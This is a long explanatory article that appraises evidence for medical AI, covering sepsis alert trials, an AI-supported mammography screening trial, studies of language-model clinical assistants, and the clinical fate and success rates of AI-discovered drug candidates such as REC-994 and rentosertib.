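The researchers Tej Azad, Harlan Krumholz and Suchi Saria sum up the remedy as "study form = use form", meaning that developers should test a tool with the users, information and constraints it will have in practice. Shaywitz (2026) quotes the formula with approval in *AI in Drug R&D*. Saria's group at Johns Hopkins University had already tried this approach with sepsis.

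### Sepsis alerts that a clinician confirmed

The group's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, looks for sepsis in patients' records, as Epic's model does, but also asks a clinician to confirm or dismiss each alert. In 2022 the group published results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all flagged by the software before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick they were, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in the hospital than those whose alert was not confirmed in that time, an absolute reduction of 3.3 percentage points.

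Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Like the Watson survival studies, it is also open to confounding. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team that responds late to alerts and also gives worse care.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the alert has no effect. On quiet nights clinicians confirm 80 of 100 alerts in time, and 10% of patients die. On busy nights they confirm 40 of 100, and 20% die. Of the 120 patients with a prompt confirmation, 16 die, or 13.3%. Of the other 80, 14 die, or 17.5%. Prompt confirmation appears to cut the death rate by 24%, even though the alert had no effect. The TREWS study adjusted for many differences between patients, so the real bias is probably smaller, but it could adjust only for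 what the records contained. The bias could also make the alert look worse than it is, since clinicians may respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls the TREWS study a trial, although the researchers did not assign patients or wards to groups. It contrasts TREWS with Epic's model, noting that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. This is plausible, because *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, based on interviews with 20 clinicians at a hospital that used TREWS, also attributes its acceptance to how it fitted in with their work. But the two systems also use different data and definitions of sepsis, and run in different hospitals.

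### A randomized test of a simple alarm

Researchers in Saudi Arabia ran the kind of experiment that TREWS lacked, on a much simpler alarm that used no machine learning. It alerted staff when a patient showed two of three bedside signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 60,055 patients in five hospitals.

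The hospitals turned the alerts on in nine groups of wards, one group at a time, in random order. Until a ward's turn came, the software ran there without alerting staff. This design, called a **stepped-wedge** trial, suits a hospital that intends to give every ward the tool anyway, but the patients without alerts come mostly from earlier months than the patients with them.

The middle steps, in which staff notice an alert and act on it, worked reasonably well. According to Critical Care Reviews, which appraises trials, nurses acknowledged the alert for 73% of flagged patients on wards where it was visible. On those wards, 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% on wards where the alert was hidden, and 80.8% started new antibiotics during their stay, compared with 72.2%.

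Deaths are harder to interpret. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients on the wards with alerts had died in the hospital, compared with 3.1% on the silent wards. After statistical adjustment, the risk was 15% lower with the alerts. The two results differ because of the trial's timing. It ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through. On admission, 11.8% of patients on the wards with alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more patients on the wards with alerts had weakened immune systems. Since these patients were sicker but died at about the same rate, they may well have had better care. The 15% reduction, though, depends on an estimate that about 3.7% of them would have died without the alerts, which could not be observed directly.

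The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. Critical Care Reviews gives the adjusted benefit as one death prevented for every 206 patients, or about five per 1,000. Of 1,000 patients on a ward with alerts, 146 set one off. Judging by the differences above, about 11 of them got prompt fluids and 13 got antibiotics because of the alerts. To prevent five deaths, those treatments would have had to save at least one in five of these extra patients, and a larger share if some got both. That would be a very large effect. The alerts may have helped in ways these counts leave out, such as getting antibiotics to patients an hour sooner or making nurses check on them more often. Some of the 15% may also come from the adjustment.

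More treatment brought some harm. Patients on the wards with alerts were more likely to start dialysis or a similar treatment for kidney failure (4.5% against 3.6%) and to catch *C. diff*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics (0.6% against 0.5%). Both differences remained after adjustment. *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a physician's article in Sensible Medicine, also objects that the trial counted only deaths in the hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor. It concludes that the trial should not change what hospitals do. That may be too harsh, since the trial was randomized and there is a plausible explanation for why death rates barely differed before adjustment, but hospitals can't use the trial to estimate reliably how many lives an alarm would save.

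A smaller randomized trial in Thailand did test a machine-learning alarm in one emergency department. According to the 2025 review, 68% of septic patients got antibiotics within an hour of arriving when staff had the alarm, compared with about 60% under usual care. This shows that the alarm changed what clinicians did, the fourth link.

### Cancers that screening missed

The best evidence that AI can improve on ordinary care comes from breast screening, where CAD had disappointed. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also marked suspicious spots, according to Lund University. Radiologists didn't have to believe the scores for them to take effect, which avoided a weakness of CAD.

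*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers counted **interval cancers**, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Missed cancers often show up this way, and the count doesn't depend on how the software or the radiologists assessed the image.

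| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main purpose was to check that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which was defined in advance as no more than 20% more interval cancers. It passed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The difference was about 11 cancers between two groups of 53,000 women, which could easily be chance, although some news coverage, including ecancer's, presented it as a 12% reduction. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that the researchers said the trial was too small to show superiority. The trial does support the claim that radiologists can do less reading without missing more cancers, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

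The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant but may overstate the benefit to patients. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Based on the published rates, screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 76, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. The other 65 or so might be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and finding them sooner may or may not help. Some might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had surgery or drugs they didn't need. Detecting either kind raises measured sensitivity as much as catching a dangerous cancer in time.

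It is somewhat reassuring that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which are more likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59), although these comparisons were only descriptive. The next round of screening should help show whether the extra cancers found with AI were real cancers found early. If many of them were, the AI group should then have fewer cancers than the other group. It will take years longer to learn whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

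### Language models as assistants

Language models have changed where the path from accurate output to patient benefit begins, because they can answer questions about almost any illness and patients can use them without a doctor. Studies of the models' performance from 2025 and 2026 measured very different things.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with the decisions of people using them. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they normally would. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action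 56.3% of the time. People using the models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the group without them. Participants often left out important details and sometimes passed over a correct suggestion. Volunteers given a written scenario differ from sick people, who can feel their own symptoms, so the gap in real life could be smaller or larger.

Doctors gained more from using the models. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five written cases with GPT-4 or with their usual references alone. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. Experts wrote the scoring guide, so the score measures agreement with experts, as Watson's concordance did, and the patients were fictional.

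Trusting a model can also make physicians' diagnoses worse when the model is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a model. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored about 73%, against 85% for the others, although all 44 had been trained in using AI.

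Some newer trials take place in working hospitals but measure steps in care rather than patient outcomes. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a cluster-randomized trial in which language models read patients' records and reported almost immediately on the quality of sepsis care. The outcome was the government's SEP-1 score, which rewards early treatment but does not measure how many lives it saves.

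The largest of these studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 real patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which collaborated with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The reviewers worked from the same notes that the tool had commented on, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking rather than better care.

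When the clinics followed up with patients, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take answers from about 24,000 patients in each group, more than the study had even if every patient had replied. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for any assistant to show a benefit. The models in all of these assistant studies are several generations old. Newer ones would give better answers, but they would still depend on what patients tell them and on what clinicians do next.

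## From molecule to working medicine: AI-discovered drug candidates

Software that advises doctors helps patients only if the doctors act on the advice. Drug design software doesn't depend on doctors in this way, but the molecules it proposes still have to work in patients, and most molecules don't. Announcements of the first "AI-designed" drugs rarely distinguished what the software had done from what nobody had yet tested.

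### Three claims about a drug

Most new drugs rest on three claims. The **target claim** is that a particular protein helps drive the disease, so changing what the protein does would change the course of the disease. The **molecule claim** is that a compound acts on that protein inside the body, at a dose people can tolerate. The **benefit claim** is that patients who take the drug do better than they would without it.

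Researchers support a target claim by comparing diseased tissue with healthy tissue and by blocking the protein in cells and animals. These experiments give reasons to suspect the protein, but only a drug that acts on it in patients can show that it matters in their disease. For a molecule claim, chemists measure how tightly the compound binds, and a Phase 1 trial then shows how much of it reaches the blood and what side effects it has. A benefit claim needs evidence from Phase 2 and, above all, Phase 3 trials.

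When a trial fails, it can be hard to tell which claim was wrong. Suppose 200 people with arthritis take a pill meant to block a protein in their joints, and after six months they are no better off than 200 people who took a placebo. The benefit claim has failed, at least for that dose and those patients, but this result alone doesn't show whether the target claim was wrong too. If samples of joint fluid show that the pill blocked nearly all of the protein, the target claim is probably wrong. If the pill blocked only a tenth of it, the target may still be right, and a stronger pill might work.

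AI contributed different things to the best-known candidates:

| Candidate | Company | Disease | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Design of the molecule |
| EXS-21546 | Exscientia | Cancer | Design of the molecule |
| BEN-2293 | BenevolentAI | Eczema | Design of the molecule, but not the choice of target |
| REC-994 | Recursion | Cerebral cavernous malformation, a blood vessel disorder | Matching an existing compound to the disease |
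| VRG50635 | Verge Genomics | Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) | Identifying the candidate |
| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Lung fibrosis | Choice of target and design of the molecule |

### Four drugs that stopped early

Sumitomo ran the Phase 1 study of DSP-1181, whose entry into human trials Exscientia had called a milestone in January 2020. Two years later, Sumitomo disclosed that it had abandoned the drug for not meeting the study's criteria, according to Endpoints News, which did not report the criteria or how many people took the drug. Because this was a Phase 1 study, the molecule claim probably failed. The drug never reached a trial of whether activating the serotonin receptor relieves obsessive-compulsive disorder.

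Andrew Hopkins, Exscientia's chief executive, said that his company's job was only to design the molecule and that Sumitomo made the clinical decisions. That is a fair point about the decision to stop, but if the molecule was unsuitable for people, its design was at least part of the problem.

Exscientia had more control over EXS-21546, a cancer drug that entered human trials in December 2020. In October 2023 it ended the combined Phase 1 and 2 study because its modeling suggested the drug was unlikely to reach a suitable **therapeutic index**, the margin between a dose that works and a dose that harms. If a drug needs 100 mg to slow a tumor and becomes dangerous at 110 mg, doctors have almost no room to use it. Hopkins said the trial had not failed, since the company did not yet have full results, and that it had made a strategic choice to back two other cancer drugs. The company's explanation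 still bears on the molecule claim, but it rests on a prediction, and the study ended before anyone could learn whether the drug helped patients. Hopkins concluded that to raise the odds of success in the clinic, Exscientia needed both better molecules and better ways to predict from laboratory results what a drug will do in people.

BEN-2293 gave the clearest result of the four. In April 2023 BenevolentAI reported that the drug had not beaten a placebo in a Phase 2a trial (a small early Phase 2 study) in people with atopic dermatitis, the most common kind of eczema. The Endpoints News report doesn't give the trial's size or show whether the drug failed because its target protein doesn't matter in eczema or because it didn't act on the protein strongly enough.

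BenevolentAI later said that it had not used its target-finding software for this drug, but had used it for an ulcerative colitis drug that entered human trials in 2023. If so, the eczema trial of the company's lead drug could not have shown whether the software worked, whatever the result.

VRG50635 is the least documented candidate. Verge Genomics developed it for ALS, a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) lists it among the field's setbacks because it never got beyond an early-stage trial, but gives no trial size, endpoint or result. A company may drop a drug at that stage because it is unsafe, it shows no sign of working or the money runs out, so this failure can't be attributed to any of the three claims.

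### REC-994

Recursion's REC-994 is the best documented of the failures. It was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformation (CCM), in which small blood vessels in the brain or spinal cord swell into clusters that can bleed. Patients risk seizures, headaches and strokes, and their only treatments are surgery and focused radiation. Recursion's method of photographing diseased cells did not require choosing a target protein first. The first version of its software picked out REC-994, which removes superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen, according to Fierce Biotech's *Recursion's phase 2 brain disease trial yields scant evidence of efficacy*.

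The Phase 2 trial randomly assigned 62 patients to 200 mg of the drug, 400 mg or a placebo for 12 months. In September 2024, Recursion (2024) announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint of safety and tolerability. Side effects were about as frequent and severe with the drug as with the placebo. This supports the claim that people can tolerate the molecule, but it can't show that the drug treats the disease.

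The company had only "trends" on that question. Brain scans suggested that the lesions, and the rings of iron left around them by old bleeding, had shrunk in the 400 mg group compared with the placebo group. Neither patients nor doctors reported any improvement. Recursion acknowledged that the study was too small to show statistical significance, but its research chief, Najat Khan, called the result "an early proof-of-platform milestone". Investors seem to have been less impressed, as the shares fell by a double-digit percentage, according to *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (Rogelberg, 2025).

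Trends like these can easily arise by chance. If researchers compare two doses of a useless drug with a placebo on four measures, they make eight comparisons, and about four will favor the drug. With roughly 20 patients in each group, the differences can be sizable. Measures taken on the same patients also tend to move together, so one dose can look good on several at once. In the REC-994 trial, the results at 200 mg were unfavorable to the drug, though also not statistically significant. That pattern could mean that the drug works only at the higher dose, or it could be due to chance.

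The longer follow-up settled most of the doubt. Of the patients who completed the 12 months, 80% entered an extension in which those on placebo switched to 400 mg. If the drug worked, their lesions or symptoms should have begun to improve. In May 2025 Recursion (2025) reported no promising trends in that group, on scans or in how well patients functioned. Patients who stayed on 400 mg did not continue their earlier trend, and their disease looked "indistinguishable from natural history", the course it takes without treatment. The company ended the program, three months after presenting the 12-month data as promising at a stroke conference in Los Angeles.

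The claim that REC-994 benefits patients therefore failed, at least at these doses. The reason is less clear. The September 2024 announcement lists biological markers among the trial's secondary measures but reports no results for them, so it does not show whether the drug reduced superoxide in the lesions. Perhaps superoxide matters less in patients than in the photographed cells, or perhaps too little of the drug reached the brain. The patients' organization, Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, was more hopeful. Its *Statement from Recursion regarding REC-994 Trial* notes that the infrastructure and know-how for future trials in the disease now exist.

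Recursion cut two other clinical programs in the same update. One was a drug for neurofibromatosis type 2, a genetic disorder that causes tumors on nerves. Only the lower dose passed an interim check meant to catch trials unlikely to succeed, and few tumors shrank much. The other was the *C. diff* drug that had passed its test in healthy volunteers. Recursion decided to offer it to other companies because newer treatments had lowered the infection's recurrence rate to about 5%, which left little need for it.

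Another Recursion drug, REC-4881, looks more promising. It is for familial adenomatous polyposis, an inherited condition in which people develop hundreds or thousands of polyps that can turn into cancer. According to PharmaVoice, Recursion licensed the compound from the drug company Takeda after Recursion's software matched its mechanism to the disease. Among the first six patients in Phase 2, the median reduction in polyps after 13 weeks was 43%. Five improved by between 31% and 82%, and the sixth got substantially worse. These changes are much larger than any REC-994 produced, but the study has no placebo group, and fewer polyps is still a proxy for less cancer. Recursion (2026) has since begun discussing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what approval would require.

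### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most ambitious of these drugs because Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The approved drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its target-finding software combined data from scarred tissue with research papers, patents and maps of how proteins interact, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first on one of its lists. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, once researchers knew the shape of a key part of TNIK, a second program generated molecules designed to bond with it and to fill a deep pocket nearby with a water-repelling piece. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in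 preclinical and clinical models* reports that the resulting compound reduced scarring in animals, and that a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers found it safe enough for further testing.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 12-week Phase 2a trial, which enrolled 71 patients in China. Forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9 mL). In the placebo group it fell by an average of 20.3 mL (95% confidence interval from a fall of 116.1 mL to a rise of 75.6 mL).

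Those intervals describe how each group changed over time, but the drug's effect is the difference between the groups, about 119 mL. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range for that difference from 10 mL in the placebo's favor to nearly 250 mL in the drug's favor. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't quite rule out the possibility that the drug had no effect.

The placebo figure also changed. Insilico first announced the result in November 2024 and put the placebo group's fall at 62.3 mL, according to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*. With the published figure, the drug's apparent advantage is about a quarter smaller. Early figures often change in the full analysis, so this need not mean that anything went wrong. But the change totals about 700 mL across 17 people, which a few patients could account for.

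Lung capacity was a secondary measure. As with REC-994, the primary endpoint was safety, here the share of patients with at least one adverse event of any kind during treatment. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) also gives the number of patients with serious ones:

| | Placebo | 30 mg once a day | 30 mg twice a day | 60 mg once a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
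| Patients | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| With any adverse event | 12 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| With a serious adverse event | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The primary endpoint barely differed between groups, but it counts mild diarrhea the same as a liver injury. Serious events were more than twice as common at the highest dose as on placebo, although with so few patients that could be chance. Xu and colleagues describe treatment-related serious events as rare and similar across groups.

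Seven patients in the trial stopped treatment because of liver problems, four of them while also taking nintedanib, one of the standard drugs, according to Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose (67%) finished the course, compared with 88% on the placebo. If the six who stopped were doing worse than the rest, an average based mainly on those who finished would overstate the drug's benefit.

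The investigators caution that the groups were small, the follow-up was short and all the patients lived in China. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive, although patients on the highest dose reported less trouble with coughing.

Two findings make it more plausible that the drug had an effect. Insilico reports that lung capacity improved more at higher doses, a pattern less likely to arise by chance than a good result in a single group. Proteins linked to scarring and inflammation also changed as expected if the drug was acting on TNIK. This indirectly supports the target and molecule claims together, as joint fluid does in the arthritis example.

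Insilico had planned a global Phase 2b trial of about 270 patients. It then decided to go straight to Phase 3 in China instead, while preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received a dose, and called the study the first Phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. The trial will randomly assign 320 patients at 47 centers to the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The primary endpoint is the yearly rate at which lung capacity declines, according to GeneOnline.

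That will be a much better test than 12 weeks in groups of 18. Other lung fibrosis drugs have succeeded and failed in trials of about this length. Amgen dropped one in 2024 after it missed every primary and secondary endpoint in a 52-week Phase 2 study, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. Nerandomilast, a conventional drug from Boehringer Ingelheim, succeeded in a Phase 3 trial of 1,177 patients in 36 countries, according to AJMC (2025). Patients on its higher dose still lost an average of 114.7 mL of lung capacity in a year, but less than patients on the placebo. If rentosertib's patients kept a gain of even half the 98.4 mL for a year, it would be a remarkable drug. But the rentosertib trial is about a quarter the size of Boehringer's and all its centers are in China, so it will show less about rare side effects and about patients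 elsewhere.

### What speed bought

The companies had promised to find good molecules quickly, and some of them did. Insilico says it now chooses a compound for preclinical development in 12 to 18 months, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per program. By July 2026 it had chosen 31 such compounds, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials.

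Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a briefing that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico identified TNIK, rentosertib's target, at the end of 2019 and took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound. It expects Phase 3 results in December 2029 and, if they are good, approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years after it found the target.

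By Insilico's own figures, the faster start saved between one and two and a half years. Without it, the same drug would have taken about 12 to 13 years, so AI shortened total development by roughly a tenth to a fifth. That is worthwhile for people with a disease that kills half of its patients within a few years, but it is a much smaller reduction than Exscientia advertised for its preclinical work, which it said took a quarter of the usual time. DSP-1181 saved about three and a half years at the start but was dropped two years later.

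Recursion had promised to put 100 drug candidates into human trials in ten years. In October 2023, with the decade nearly over, it had four in trials. By May 2025 it described its pipeline as more than five programs, some of them still preclinical. None of its drugs had reached the market by September 2025, Rogelberg reports.

### What became of the companies

By October 2023 Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Recursion had combined losses of more than $1.5 billion, and each company's shares had fallen by at least 75% since it went public in 2021 or 2022. BenevolentAI laid off many of its staff after the eczema trial, restructured again in December 2024, left the Amsterdam stock exchange in March 2025 and merged with Osaka Holdings. Exscientia became part of Recursion in November 2024. In the first quarter of 2025 the combined company lost $203 million on revenue of $15 million, and it expected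 its money to last until mid-2027.

Scott Schoenhaus, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, blames much of the trouble on high interest rates and some on spending cuts at the big drug companies. Investors made more than 40 deals with AI drug companies in 2021, worth about $1.8 billion, but fewer than 20 in roughly the first eight months of 2025, worth about half as much. Interest rates surely hurt, but they hurt all of biotechnology, and the three pioneers' shares did worse than the biotechnology market as a whole. Investors were also still funding new companies, four of which raised $673 million in a few months of 2023.

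Large drug companies kept paying for the software too. Recursion had received $130 million from Sanofi by May 2025, including $7 million for finding promising molecules against a target in the immune system. Those payments are evidence that the software is useful to chemists, a more modest claim than the one that attracted investors.

### Most drugs fail anyway

The companies' defenders reasonably point out that nearly all drug candidates fail. At the usual approval rate of 5% to 10%, the chance that three ordinary drugs would all fail is between 73% and 86%. The failures of DSP-1181, EXS-21546 and BEN-2293, the first three AI-designed drugs to be stopped, are therefore no worse than expected. Even if AI had doubled the odds of approval from 10% to 20%, all three would still have failed about half the time. Supporters add that some successful products, such as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine and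 the psoriasis drug zasocitinib, were developed with some use of AI but aren't labeled as AI drugs.

This defense answers the claim that the failures prove AI is useless in drug discovery, but it doesn't justify the original hopes. Patrick Malone, an investor at KdT Ventures, told Endpoints News that someone who believed the publicity would have expected success rates to go from 5% to 90%, when "maybe 6% or 7%" was realistic. Three failures in a row would happen once in a thousand tries if the success rate were 90%, and about four times in five if it were 7%.

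Recursion's goal counted every drug that entered human trials, even if it later failed, so the usual failure rate doesn't excuse the company's shortfall either. It fell short in the part of the work that its software was supposed to speed up.

The failure rate also makes the number of candidates more important. If AI leaves a drug's odds in the clinic at 5% to 10%, its main value is letting companies try more drugs for the same time and money. A hundred candidates would produce five to ten approved medicines, which would have made Recursion one of the most productive drug companies in the world. Four candidates would produce an average of 0.2 to 0.4 medicines, with at least a 65% chance of producing none. Insilico's 13 cleared compounds would produce about one at the same odds.

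## What the success rates of "AI-discovered" drugs show

The number of medicines that Insilico's 13 cleared compounds will yield depends on whether AI improves a drug's odds in human trials. Analysts have tried to measure this by counting how many AI-discovered drugs pass each phase, but they disagree about which drugs to count.

### Which drugs belong

People loosely call a drug **AI-discovered** if AI substantially helped to find its target, molecule or use. No official body keeps a list. The FDA's approval records and ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry, don't show whether AI was used, according to *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

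Rentosertib clearly fits the label "AI-discovered", because Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule. Other drugs fit it only partly. REC-4881 and REC-994 were existing compounds that Recursion's software matched to a disease, using photographs of cells in the case of REC-994. GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is new, but Generate Biomedicines says only that it "optimized" the antibody with AI to bind tightly to a protein called TSLP and last longer in the body.

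Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is the most successful of these drugs and the hardest to classify as AI-discovered. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Nimbus Therapeutics, an American startup, found it by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with machine learning and physics-based simulations of molecules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Drug makers already knew TYK2 was a target. Bristol Myers Squibb's pill Sotyktu, which blocks the same enzyme, won approval in 2022, and that December the Japanese company Takeda bought zasocitinib for $4 billion, BioPharma Dive reported.

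BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* labels the drug "AI-designed", but Nimbus's own head of research, Peter Tummino, said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020.

To see how much the definition matters, take these four drugs and zasocitinib together with the four that stopped early (DSP-1181, EXS-21546, BEN-2293 and VRG50635):

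| Definition | Drugs that qualify | Reached Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the target and designed the molecule | 1 (rentosertib) | 1 of 1 |
| AI helped to design the molecule | 6 (also DSP-1181, EXS-21546, BEN-2293, GB-0895, zasocitinib) | 3 of 6 |
| AI helped to find the target, the molecule or the use | All 9 | 3 of 9 |

These nine famous drugs are not a fair sample, so the fractions don't estimate how well AI drugs do in general. But changing only the definition of "AI-discovered" moves the share that reached Phase 3 from a third to all of them.

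Even with a fixed definition, analysts can disagree about what the software did. IntuitionLabs writes that BenevolentAI's software proposed the target of BEN-2293, which contradicts the company's account. IntuitionLabs counts a drug if its maker credits AI in a press release, a filing or a paper, so the decision is left largely to companies with an interest in the answer. Its table of selected candidates includes a lymphoma drug from Schrödinger, a company known for physics-based simulation, but leaves out zasocitinib, which Nimbus designed with Schrödinger, according to Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*.

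### What zasocitinib adds

Zasocitinib has evidence that the other candidates lack. In two Phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda then tested it directly against Sotyktu (deucravacitinib). At week 16, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu, according to the trial's lead investigator in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026).

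Both pills block TYK2, so the choice of target can't explain that gap. Stein Gold attributes it to zasocitinib acting more selectively on the enzyme and shutting down an inflammatory signal for longer. Those are properties of the molecule, so this is good evidence that computer-aided design can produce a better medicine. It is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody can separate what machine learning contributed from what the physics simulations and Nimbus's chemists did. It also doesn't show whether software can pick a good target, since Nimbus started from a known one.

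### Twenty-one of 24, and four of ten

The most quoted success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues in *Drug Discovery Today*. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. By the end of 2023, 24 had completed Phase 1 and 21 of those (87.5%) had succeeded, a rate the paper gave as 80% to 90%. Ten had Phase 2 results and four of those (40%) had succeeded, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*.

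These samples are so small that luck could have greatly affected the success rates. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, is 69% to 96% for Phase 1 and 17% to 69% for Phase 2. Both intervals use the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

The conclusion for Phase 1 depends on the historical rate used for comparison. *Redefining drug discovery* gives 40% to 65%, and the whole interval for AI-discovered drugs lies above that range. If ordinary drugs pass 65% of the time, 21 or more out of 24 would pass by chance only about once in 75 tries. But about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1 according to the FDA's guide, and that figure falls just inside the interval. At 70%, 21 or more would pass by chance about once in 24 tries. AI-discovered drugs therefore probably did better than usual in Phase 1, but it is unclear by how much.

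The Phase 2 interval is so wide that the data fit a true success rate of 20%, which would be much worse than the historical rate, or 65%, which would be much better. The historical rate is about 40% by the analysis's own comparison and about 33% by the FDA's. Insilico's researchers wrote in their 2025 paper on rentosertib that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase 2 at "similar levels" to other drugs. Ten results are too few to establish that, though nobody has yet demonstrated a difference either.

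Jayatunga and colleagues also estimated that an AI-discovered drug has a 9% to 18% chance of getting from Phase 1 to the market, against the usual 5% to 10%, according to Santoro. The estimate assumes that these drugs will pass Phase 3 at the historical rate, and their Phase 2 rate was ordinary, so the entire gain comes from Phase 1. If the usual Phase 1 success rate is 50%, the 87.5% rate for AI-discovered drugs is 1.75 times as high, which is close to the estimated doubling. If the usual rate is 70%, theirs is only 1.25 times as high, and the 5% to 10% chance of reaching the market rises to about 6% to 13%.

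Of 100 ordinary drugs entering Phase 1, 50 would pass, and 20 of those would then pass Phase 2. Of 100 AI-discovered drugs, 88 would pass Phase 1 and 35 of those would pass Phase 2. That is a gain of 15 drugs ready for Phase 3. But 53 drugs would fail in Phase 2 instead of 30, and each success would still take two and a half Phase 2 trials on average, at about $13 million each.

### What counts as passing

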